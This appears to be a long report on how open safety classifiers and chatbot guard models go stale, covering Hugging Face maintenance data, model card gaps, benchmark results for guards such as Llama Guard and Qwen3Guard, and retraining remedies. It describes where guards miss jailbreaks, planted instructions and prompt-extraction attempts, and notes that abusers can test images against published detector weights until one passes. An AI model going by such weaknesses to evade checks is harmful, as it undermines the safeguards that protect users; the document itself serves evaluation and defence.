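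Each website makes the same number of mistakes whether it shares a detector with other sites or uses a different one, but sharing changes who is affected. When the detectors differ, many photographers have a picture blocked somewhere but can post it elsewhere. A shared detector affects fewer people, but they can't post the picture on any of the sites. This is worse if the errors fall on one group, such as people who post pictures of breastfeeding.

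If ten websites use the same model to detect explicit images, someone who finds an image that gets past one can post it on all ten. Published weights make this easier, because an abuser can test images on their own computer until one passes.

Using ten different models would only partly solve the problem, because classifiers don't make independent errors. Text models trained on Jigsaw's comments learned from the same annotators' labels, and two very different image models in UnsafeBench missed many of the same hateful pictures. Variety helps more when the models' training data and definitions differ more, so ten versions of one model would add very little.

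The Open Source Initiative makes the related argument that when developers publish weights without the training data or code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, and concentration spreads those decisions further. Falcons.ai, for example, keeps its labels private. A website that installs its detector without testing it adopts the company's idea of an explicit image, and users whose pictures are blocked can't find out what that idea is.

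How much harm this does depends on how many websites use the same model, and whether they choose their own thresholds or have people review the flags. Download counts don't measure any of these things. A direct test would run the most downloaded detectors on the same recent images, including harmless ones, and count the images they all get wrong. It would need only the published weights and a few thousand carefully labelled images.

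## What upkeep published models receive, 2023 to 2026

Most models on Hugging Face change little after their developers upload them. In November 2023, 71% had fewer than five commits. Of the 1.12 million models in a later study, only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes by December 2024. Few model cards report any tests or risks. These figures cover models of every kind, so a particular safety classifier may get more or less attention than average. An inactive repository isn't necessarily neglected, because some models can do their job for years without a commit.

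### Counting commits

For *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected data on more than 380,000 models on 6 November 2023. The median model had three commits and one author. Three commits may only have created the repository, uploaded the weights and added a model card. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes, so much of this work probably took place in one sitting.

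The average was 7.2 commits because a few repositories had enormous counts, including one with 97,237. The researchers attribute such counts mostly to automatic commits, such as those from a training script that uploads the weights after every step. A model could gain hundreds of commits this way in one night and never change again. Two of the most common commit authors on the hub were bots, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot, so a recent commit to an old model doesn't prove that its developer has resumed work on it.

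Castaño and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort 2.76 million commits into Swanson's maintenance categories based on their commit messages. The model classified 89.3% as perfective, 6.1% as adaptive and 2.5% as corrective, and the researchers conclude that developers concentrate on small improvements.

That conclusion is hard to apply to staleness because the perfective group includes both "update pytorch_model.bin", which replaces the weights, and "update README.md", which might correct a spelling mistake. The sorting was also only roughly accurate. The researchers checked 125 messages by hand and agreed with 86% of the labels, but labeling every commit perfective might have done about as well.

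They also used k-means, an algorithm that puts similar items together, to divide the models into two groups based on six measures: number of commits, commits per month, average gap, longest gap, number of authors and share of discussions closed. The table gives averages for each group.

| | "High maintenance" | "Low maintenance" |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 62,818 (16.4%) | 319,477 (83.6%) |
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
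| Days between commits | 8 | 61 |
| Longest gap in days | 171 | 256 |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Downloads | 11,390 | 241 |
| Accuracy reported by developers | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The label "high maintenance" overstates the upkeep these models receive, since they went almost six months without a commit at some point. Automatic commits also inflate several of the measures that define the group. The difference in reported accuracy between maintenance groups is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because developers measured accuracy on different tasks, but it does not suggest that more actively maintained models are more accurate.

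### What changes after the upload

Castaño and colleagues divided each model's history into five stages to see which files developers edit as a model matures. The share of edits made to pytorch_model.bin, the usual weights file, fell over time. The share made to config.json, which holds settings, rose in the middle stages and then fell. The researchers describe this as a move from building the model to adjusting its settings and documentation, although the README's share slipped too. The five stages cover a model's development, however long it took, and for many models that may have been only a few hours.

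Their 2024 paper on how models change has better evidence about later upkeep because it measures the time between commits. Castaño and colleagues sampled 50,000 models from the same 2023 data and used one of Google's Gemini models to classify about 235,000 commits, this time using the names of the changed files and the edits to settings as well as the commit messages. Among commits made more than a week after the previous one, 40% changed the documentation, a higher share than after any shorter gap. Changes to how a model trains were more common when commits came within a day of each other.

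Only about 550 of the 380,000 models, or one in 700, had tagged releases, which attach a name such as "v1.0" to one state of the repository. Users can still identify an untagged version by its commit, but they have to know to record it.

The 2024 paper also compares 173 releases from 27 models. Between releases, the weights changed but the architecture mostly did not, as expected if the developers had trained the same model further. Some developers on the hub therefore update weights and number the versions. The researchers chose only from models with at least five releases, though, so these developers are unusual.

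Commits on Hugging Face don't show all upkeep. Some developers keep a model's code on GitHub, as Unitary does with Detoxify, and fix it there without changing the copy of the weights on Hugging Face.

A model's creation date can also be misleading. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) explains that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every earlier model. A classifier uploaded in early 2020 therefore looks about two years newer than it is. This may be why so many of the most downloaded models in summer 2026 appeared to date from 2022.

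### Why users rarely repair a model together

Open-source programs often survive their original developer's departure because a community keeps fixing them. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for similar communities around models. They collected 1,122,334 models from Hugging Face, along with every discussion and pull request (a change that someone proposes and the repository's owner can accept) between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 94,997 of the models had any discussions or pull requests. On average, these models had two participants and their activity lasted 43 days.

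The most common pattern was obsolescence. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments and contributors fell steeply in the first 50 days and then stayed low. The decline was strongest for models with more than 100 contributors. Choksi and colleagues contrast this with open-source software, where popular projects usually last longer. Their measure of decline may explain part of the difference, since a model that draws hundreds of people at its launch can lose more of them than one that draws ten.

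Some users formed what the researchers call nomadic communities, which follow a subject from model to model. Their main example is users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on Apple computers. These users gather around each newly released model, often to solve problems running it, and then leave for the next one. Users of an old classifier might also move to a newer one, taking with them what they had learned about the old one's mistakes.

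Persistent communities were rare. One formed around Whisper-large-v2, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, but a single Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of its comments. Geneformer, which analyses gene activity, came closer to an ordinary open-source project. People outside its team proposed substantial technical changes, and its maintainer answered their questions. Of the models with the ten most persistent communities, only Geneformer had both an open training process and no restrictions on use.

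Choksi and colleagues argue that weights are less suited than code to joint repair. Suppose a classifier keeps flagging the harmless sentence "My dog is a little monster". If the fault were in a word list, a volunteer could delete one entry, and a reviewer would see exactly what had changed. In a neural network, the sentence's score depends on many weights that also affect the scores of other posts, so there is no single entry to delete.

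To fix a mistake in a published classifier, a volunteer would have to train the model further, which requires suitable data and computing power, and then upload a complete new set of weights. A reviewer could not tell from the weights whether the new model had started to miss real insults. If a second volunteer had meanwhile fixed a different mistake, nobody could safely combine the two files as programmers combine edits to separate lines of code. Outsiders therefore mostly improve the documentation. The original developers have little reason to update old weights when they could use the same computing power for a new model.

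Users could still help by reporting mistakes, but they seem to use discussion pages mainly to get support. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 662 threads about 38 much-discussed language models on Hugging Face. Of these, 137 were about access or licences and 121 about getting the models to run, but only four were about bias or moderation. Users of a safety classifier would probably complain about wrong labels more often, since labels are all it produces. They may also complain elsewhere. Choksi and colleagues note that much discussion of open models takes place on Discord and Reddit, where their study could not count it.

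### Who is still publishing

A model's upkeep often depends on one person. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* covers 16 individuals, only six of whom had published a new model in 2025. Sam Lowe, known for a popular emotion classifier, had published none since 2023, and Emily Alsentzer, who made a medical language model, none since 2020. Most of the companies, universities and other organizations were still active. Bourdois collected the data on 1 October, so a few more individuals may have published a model before the year ended.

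Whether a publisher releases new models is an imperfect sign of whether it maintains old ones. Falcons.ai, one of the 50, released its newer nudity detector without updating the old one. Someone who has published nothing since 2023 might still answer questions about an earlier model and correct its files. Still, the count suggests that many popular models depend on people who have moved on to other work, and such people are less likely to collect new examples and retrain the models.

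### Tests and risks on model cards

Re-evaluating a model doesn't change its weights, so the model card is the natural place to look for a record of it. Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of 238 words. Cards for models adapted from other models tended to be shorter and more like templates. Many safety classifiers, including Detoxify's, are adapted models.

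*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) scanned the cards of 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed". The table gives the results, with earlier figures from a study by Federica Pepe and others, which Choksi and colleagues cite.

| Models | Information on the card | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pepe and others' sample | Training data | 14% |
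| Pepe and others' sample | Possible bias | 18% |
| 456,545 ready-to-use models | Any evaluation | 15.9% |
| 456,545 ready-to-use models | Risks and limitations | 2.2% |
| 7,092 models with known size and training data | Any evaluation | 23.2% |
| 7,092 models with known size and training data | Risks and limitations | 7.9% |

The 18% and 2.2% figures come from different samples, and Chakraborti and colleagues say their figure for risks was much lower than in earlier work because they removed placeholder text. The gap therefore doesn't mean that documentation got worse.

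Among the 7,092 better-documented models, those with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having listed risks, after adjusting for size, popularity and other features. Among 789 language models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, however, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with roughly half the odds of having listed risks. A classifier's high test score is therefore not a reliable sign that its developer has looked for weaknesses.

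Even the 15.9% figure is weak evidence of re-evaluation, because the scan checked only whether the developer had filled in the evaluation section, not when the test took place or whether anyone had repeated it. A single test on the day of release would count. The share of cards with a repeated test can't be higher than 15.9% and is probably far lower.

*Silent Updates* (2026) sets out separate audit questions for model providers on whether the model card names the exact version they tested, and whether they repeat and republish the safety evaluation after updating the model. If only an update triggers a new test, a classifier that never changes would never be retested. Its developer would need a different trigger, such as a fixed date or a marked change in what people post.

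Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. Publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for incomplete model cards. Users made up for missing information by running their own tests, comparing several websites and looking at what other users thought.

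About 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted answered the survey, so those who did may care more about documentation than most. It asked them to rate ten kinds of information for choosing a model, including its size, licence and benchmark results. The list did not include the date of the last test or the age of the training data, so the survey can't show how much users worry about staleness. Users who test a model themselves may avoid a bad choice, but if they keep the results private, the next person to download the model can't learn from them.

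### Does a quiet repository mean neglect?

A developer could argue that a published model is finished. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a known version of an open-weight model is fixed by definition, which makes evaluations and comparisons more reliable. An unexpected update makes them less reliable, as it did for Perspective's users.

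An older classifier can still be adequate when the task stays the same. A researcher who wants to repeat a measurement from 2020 needs the 2020 weights. A library sorting comments from the years covered by the training data may not need a newer model. A classifier can also remain useful on current material if the wording and the rules barely change, as in the Chinese posts about gender. In all these cases, the software must still load the model correctly, and someone must have checked that the model works on the material in question.

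It fails for a forum that needs to catch this month's abuse. The older model in the German newspaper experiment fell far behind once the pandemic began, but a repository, if it had had one, would not have shown this.

A user can learn more from the date of the newest training examples, the date of the last test and the data it used, and whether the owner still responds to reported problems. The developer could add the dates of the training data to the model card in a few minutes.

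A new test takes much more work. To estimate a recall of about 90% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138, harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, finding that many in a random sample means reading about 13,800 posts. At ten seconds each, that would take one person 38 hours, or 115 hours in total if three annotators each read every post. A company with paid moderators could do this every year, but someone who uploaded a classifier as a side project in 2021 probably won't.

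## Guard models for chatbots and their performance on unseen prompts, 2023 to 2026

Open-source safety classifiers are rarely re-evaluated after publication, but some guard models have been. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested published guards on prompts that the guards' developers had probably not used in training. In one comparison of ten guards, the guard with the largest drop in accuracy scored 91% on public prompts and 34% on new ones. It had come out the same year, so age can't be the only reason guards misclassify unfamiliar prompts.

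### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta set the pattern with Llama Guard in 2023. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, describe it as a language model that reads a list of hazards together with the text it has to judge. A check usually goes like this:

1. The operator's software puts the hazard list and the conversation into one block of text. To check a user's message, it includes only that message. To check a chatbot's answer, it includes both.
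2. The guard reads the block and writes "safe" or "unsafe".
3. After "unsafe", it adds the codes of the hazards it found, such as the code for self-harm.
4. The operator's software delivers the message or blocks it.

The operator can replace the hazard list, as with other policy-prompted classifiers, but the examples that the guard learned from stay the same.

Hazard lists differ between guards. Google's ShieldGemma covers only sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, according to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). AILuminate, a standard from the industry group MLCommons, lists 12 hazards, including privacy and harmful specialist advice. If a test includes bad legal advice, ShieldGemma may miss it because that hazard isn't on its list. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left several guards out of their comparison for this reason.

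A guard can also fail by answering the prompt instead of judging it, which an ordinary classifier can't do. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and one version of IBM's Granite Guardian did so in 11.1%. These figures come from an automatic search for long, conversational responses, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

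A guard model's accuracy also depends on the instructions around the prompt, so two researchers could get very different scores from the same weights. When Young tried seven sets of instructions, the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma model ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Llama Guard from 2023 to 2025

Meta has built each new Llama Guard on a newer Llama language model. Wu and colleagues tested all four versions on TRACE, a benchmark with 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. Four language models responded to the prompts, producing 5,000 usable pairs of reasoning and final answer. The reasoning must be checked separately because it can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal. Three larger language models labelled everything by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where those models could not point to valid evidence.

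The table gives F1 on a 100-point scale. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe items and does not appear in the paper.

| Version | Year | Built on | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
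| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| Flagging everything | | | | about 73 | about 63 | about 62 |

Later versions of Llama Guard are not always better at detection. The second version was a large improvement on the first, but the fourth did worse than the third in every column. A smaller Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, scored only 48.4 on prompts.

Some of these F1 scores are a poor measure of how useful a classifier is. A program that flags everything, shown in the last row, scores about as well as Llama Guard 3 on prompts, though the two would be very different to use. This happens because F1 gives no credit for letting harmless text through. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 mostly err by missing unsafe content, while Llama Guard 2 mostly errs by flagging safe content. The definitions of harm may also differ, since TRACE has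 its own nine risk categories.

Even so, other developers' guards did much better on the same material. PolyGuard's larger model scored 91.2 on prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.4.

### Older versions in new research

Old guard models stay available after their successors come out. In 2025, Young could still test a community version of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Two 2026 papers also treated Llama Guard 3 as Meta's newest, although Llama Guard 4 had been out since 2025. In August, da Cruz Filho and colleagues called Llama Guard 3 "the current generation". In September, Mohammad and Bayazıt's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* called its larger model "the latest public release of Meta's guard series". Llama Guard 4 is the newest version in TRACE and is also included in BELLS-O, a broader 2026 comparison.

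Mohammad and Bayazıt compared Llama Guard 3 with their own detector, which analyzes a language model's internal activity. Their detector had an average F1 of 89.3 on eight benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3 had 87.8, the highest of the four guards they tested. Using the outdated Llama Guard 3 rather than Llama Guard 4 probably didn't make the new detector look better than it should, given Llama Guard 4's results on TRACE. Leaving out PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, both released in 2025, may have mattered more.

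In the August paper, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained much smaller classifiers on those labels. Llama Guard 3 had done best in their own comparison of candidate guards, but it caught only 73.6% of the 5,761 harmful prompts in their test set. A small language model trained on its labels caught 70.8%.

The researchers corrected two of the guard's known blind spots, for example by adding a missing label to 1,711 records containing personal information. Mistakes they didn't know about went into the training data. A classifier published in 2026 can therefore repeat the judgments of a guard from 2024, and its users may not realize this from its release date.

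### Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test

Developers often train and test a prompt classifier on a mixture of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the classifier's test scores, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a chatbot processes, such as an email).

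Fomin trained linear probes instead of full guard models. A linear probe classifies a prompt using a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes internally while reading it. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a program divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until it has tested on every part. Each dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing. Fomin's alternative holds out a whole dataset at a time:

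LODOᵢ = Metric(f(D∖Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here D is the full collection, Dᵢ is the dataset held out, f(D∖Dᵢ) is the classifier trained on the rest, and Metric is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets for this test, which left 17 rounds.

The probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets, meaning that it scored a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one in 0.4% and 8.8% of pairs, respectively. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

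Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The two columns use different samples, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included this source | Accuracy when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% (10,000) | 69.1% (10,000) |
| mosscap | 99.5% (27,728) | 79.4% (10,114) |
| qualifire | 95.8% (5,000) | 77.8% (5,000) |
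| enron | 99.2% (4,000) | 82.6% (10,000) |
| deepset | 80.2% (116) | 77.7% (546) |
| safeguard | 97.9% (2,060) | 96.7% (8,236) |

Part of the overall gap in AUC may come from combining the 17 rounds, because each round has its own probe and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

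### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label every prompt in these 11 datasets correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. The Enron dataset, for instance, consists of harmless office emails, so a classifier can treat a prompt's resemblance to an office email as evidence that it is harmless. Such a classifier may then miss a malicious prompt written as an office email.

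Fomin tested how easily the datasets can be told apart by training another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal numbers as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using features that a separate program had extracted from the language model.

Fomin then looked for extracted features whose usefulness depended on a single dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is:

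rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Retention is near 1 if a feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing, and near 0 if it loses nearly all its weight without one particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin called these shortcuts. Depending on the cutoff, shortcuts make up 14% to 56% of the 50 features.

These shortcuts do not fully explain the gap. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The gap was larger, at 12.5 points, on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so the one-sided datasets do not fully explain it either. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none came close to closing the gap.

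The study also ran two of Meta's published guards on the same collection. The table shows the share of each type of prompt that these guards flagged, and the share that Fomin's probe flagged at a strict threshold on unseen datasets.

| Type of prompt | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
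| Planted instructions | 27.4% | 37.3% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 100.0% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard performed very well on its main task but poorly on the others. An operator who read only the first row might expect protection that the model was not trained to provide.

### Prompts written for the test

Young's study of ten guard models used 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Every guard for which the paper gives both scores did worse on the new prompts. But the new prompts also included a smaller share of harmless ones, about 7% (10 of 145) compared with about 38% of the public prompts.

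The larger Llama Guard 3 was lenient, correctly classifying 97% of the harmless prompts but only 22% of the harmful ones, so its accuracy would fall on any collection with a smaller share of harmless prompts. The "expected" column, which is not in the paper, estimates each guard's accuracy on the new prompts if it had classified each type of prompt, harmful and harmless, as accurately as it did in the public set.

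| Guard | Public prompts | Expected on new prompts | Actual on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 91% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 85% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 83% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 59% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 51% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 27% | 24.8% |

The different mix of prompts accounts for nearly all of the larger Llama Guard 3's drop and none of Qwen3Guard's. Young suggests that the older Granite Guardian and the smaller Llama Guard 3 might be better choices against new attacks because their scores fell least. Their small drops are a weak reason to use them, since they were right on only about half of the 145 new prompts and a program that blocked every prompt would have scored 93%.

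Young thinks the strongest guards may have been trained on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also designed to be harder, and all came from one small project. With only 145 prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall but large enough to make the guards' ranking on new prompts uncertain.

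Results for the same guard vary widely between studies, even on known prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of harmful prompts in Young's test and 74% in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured an F1 of 96.4 for it on WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts, instructions and definitions of a correct answer. Young counted every prompt in two jailbreak collections as harmful, but a guard that looks for harmful content may reasonably pass a jailbreak that asks for something harmless.

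### Specialist vocabulary

A guard trained on everyday conversation may not recognise that a "haircut" in finance is a reduction in the assumed value of an asset. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Adding general material brought the dataset to 58,928 labelled prompts. Specialists labelled the 2,275 examples kept for testing.

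On that test, ExpGuard beat WildGuard, a leading general guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the dataset, because the same process produced the training and test prompts, and Fomin's results suggest that a classifier can benefit from recognizing where a prompt came from. A fairer test would use real questions from people in banks, hospitals or law firms.

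### Accuracy, speed and cost

An operator also has to consider how long a guard takes, what it costs and how often it blocks harmless messages. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on all three. Some were guards, and others were general language models prompted to judge whether a text was harmful.

The test on users' messages used 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with a language model. The table shows Qwen3Guard, which caught the most harmful prompts, and the two systems whose detection rates did not differ significantly from its own. Costs are for checking one prompt at a time.

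| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| ministral-3b | General model | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |

Qwen3Guard was the fastest of the three but the most expensive. Processing prompts in batches would cut its cost to $0.004 per 1,000, so busy and small services might reasonably choose different models.

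The 0.0% false-positive rate in the first row comes from only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 1%. Where harmful messages are rare, even that rate could make many of the guard's flags wrong, as in the earlier forum example.

The ranking was different for jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The median rate of such false alarms was 50.4% for specialized detectors and 14.2% for general models. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the specialized systems respond more to the form of an attack than to what the person is asking for. Prompt injection was an exception, as a small open detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of attacks with 0.3% false alarms.

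Newer general models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 25.6% for version 4.5, and caught almost the same share of harmful ones. GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but its detection rate fell from 90.5% to 86.4%. An operator who upgrades automatically could lose some protection.

The researchers also found that ministral-3b had apparently gained an advantage in their own test by recognizing text written by a related Mistral model. In an early run, ministral-3b came first with about 97%, which seemed suspicious because the related model had written the generated prompts. After another model reworded those 380 prompts, ministral-3b's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved.

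### Ageing or narrow training?

Qwen3Guard caught 95% of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O but classified only 34% of Young's new prompts correctly. The choice of prompts is a likelier explanation for this gap than the model's age. Waibl and colleagues included only clear cases in BELLS-O and took some from existing datasets, while Young set out to write difficult prompts. If age were the main problem, Qwen3Guard should have done worse on BELLS-O, which is the later test by about a year.

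Fomin's test doesn't measure ageing either. It holds out each dataset in turn, regardless of its age, so a loss of accuracy shows only that the source was unfamiliar. The financial, medical and legal terms in ExpGuard are mostly long established, so a guard model that can't handle them already had that weakness when it was released.

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) describe in *GuardNet* how narrow training affected their small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The first version did well on data like its training data, but its F1 fell to 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen. Later, the team removed sources whose licences did not allow commercial use, and F1 fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining sources recovered only 0.023, so more training may not make up for data that developers can no longer use.

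GuardNet's own test results should be read with caution. The finished system had an F1 of 0.92 on 50 prompts that Neves and colleagues generated with a language model, and they acknowledge that some may resemble the training data. On 200 prompts from a public benchmark held out of training, the AUC was 0.747. An intermediate version had an F1 of 0.667 on the same prompts, which is the score it would get by flagging every prompt, since half of the benchmark's prompts are harmful.

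Ageing in guard models is easier to see where chatbots have started producing new kinds of text. Fomin could not test Llama Guard or Prompt Guard 2 on attacks against AI agents, because their input formats have no place for descriptions of an agent's tools. Wu and colleagues found that 14 of 18 guards did best on prompts and worst on reasoning, with average F1 scores of 75.8 and 66.3. Some of that gap reflects the smaller share of unsafe items among the reasoning texts. But few chatbots showed long reasoning when the first Llama Guard came out, so its developers had little reason to train it to handle it.

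A chatbot operator with dated records could separate the two causes by repeating the German newspaper experiment with two copies of a guard, one trained on old prompts and the other on recent ones. A third copy, trained on old prompts from a wider range of sources, would show how much of the first copy's drop in performance broader training could have prevented.

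## Attempts to keep classifiers current or replace them, 2022 to 2026

Developers and researchers have tried four remedies for stale classifiers. They retrain the model on newer examples, replace its built-in definition of harm with a written policy, leave the model unchanged but retest it periodically, or hand it to an organization that can maintain it longer than its original developer could. Retraining helps most with new slang but requires new labels each time. A policy is quick to edit when a website's rules change, but OpenAI's published tests of its policy-prompted classifier did not cover new slang. The table shows how each remedy affects the five causes of staleness.

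| Remedy | New wording | Changed norms | Changed share of harmful items | Out-of-domain reuse | Changes in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Fixes it, given recent labelled posts | Fixes it if people relabel the old posts | Helps if someone also resets the threshold | Fixes it, given examples from the new use | Helps if the developer moves to current libraries |
| Written policy | Helps with terms that someone adds | Fixes it if the model follows the policy | No effect | Helps if the model can handle the format | No effect |
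| Fixed version, repeated tests | Reveals it | Reveals it if annotators apply current rules | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Lasting steward | Helps only by paying for retraining | Helps only by paying for new labels or policies | Helps only by paying for new tests | Can warn users | Fixes it through ordinary maintenance |

### Retraining on newer posts

The most direct remedy is to label recent posts and retrain the model. In the Italian experiment, this raised AlBERTo's macro F1 by up to 9 points. The largest gain took about 10,000 recent tweets. At ten seconds per tweet, one person could label them in 28 hours, and having three people label every tweet would take 83 hours in total. A newspaper could pay for that, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer, who would have to repeat it when the topics changed.

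The timing of retraining also matters. In the German newspaper experiment, retraining just before the pandemic would have gained almost nothing, and the new model would have been out of date within weeks. Labelling a small random sample each month would have been a better guide to when to retrain than a fixed schedule.

The sample needs to be at least partly random. Choosing examples by the current model's scores, as OpenAI partly does, can miss unfamiliar slang. A post that uses it may score close to 0 because the training data contained those words only in harmless posts. Unless some examples come from a random draw or from user reports, the next version will probably miss the same slang.

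A developer can continue training a classifier's existing weights on each new batch of posts, which researchers call lifelong or continual learning. This takes less computing time than retraining from scratch, but it can overwrite part of what the model had learned, so the model may stop recognizing older abuse. Developers usually guard against this by mixing some old examples into each new batch, which is difficult when the old examples are gone, as nearly all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are.

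Developers can also teach a model a new insult by taking abusive posts from the old training data, replacing an older insult with the new one, and training on the altered posts. If the new insult is also an ordinary word, they need harmless examples too. Otherwise, a model that has learned "gammon" as an insult may flag recipes that mention it. This method takes much less work than labelling new posts, but somebody has to notice the insult first.

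Developers use adversarial data collection to find a model's mistakes before abusers do. In each round, people write posts that fool the current model, annotators label them, and the developer trains a new version on the labeled posts. *Hatevolution* found no clear benefit to RoBERTa-dyna from extra rounds, perhaps because people can only write in the slang they know at the time.

Newer projects automate some of this work. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, trained on about 328,000 synthetic examples. The team added typing errors, paraphrases and leetspeak (spellings such as "h4te"), which should help the model recognize disguised versions of existing words. New slang is harder to cover, because a language model can't write words coined after its training. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models that wrote AprielGuard's unsafe examples, dates from 2023.

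Stepanov and Smechov (2026) trained Opir, a family of small classifiers, on a mixture that included synthetic unsafe prompts, translations and difficult examples. They found the difficult examples with methods inspired by red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model fail. They report that Opir matches or beats the strongest open guard models on most benchmarks. Because the training data was mixed, it is hard to tell how much the difficult examples contributed. Some training examples and some test prompts came from the same source, WildGuardMix, so Opir may have benefited from that familiarity.

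Opir's clearest advantage is speed. Its median time to check a 1,024-token text was under 30 milliseconds, and the smallest version's was under 10. Models this small are also relatively cheap to retrain, though labelling costs the same whatever the model's size.

The best objection to retraining is that it only helps people who install the new weights, and few people downloaded Falcons.ai's retrained nudity detector.

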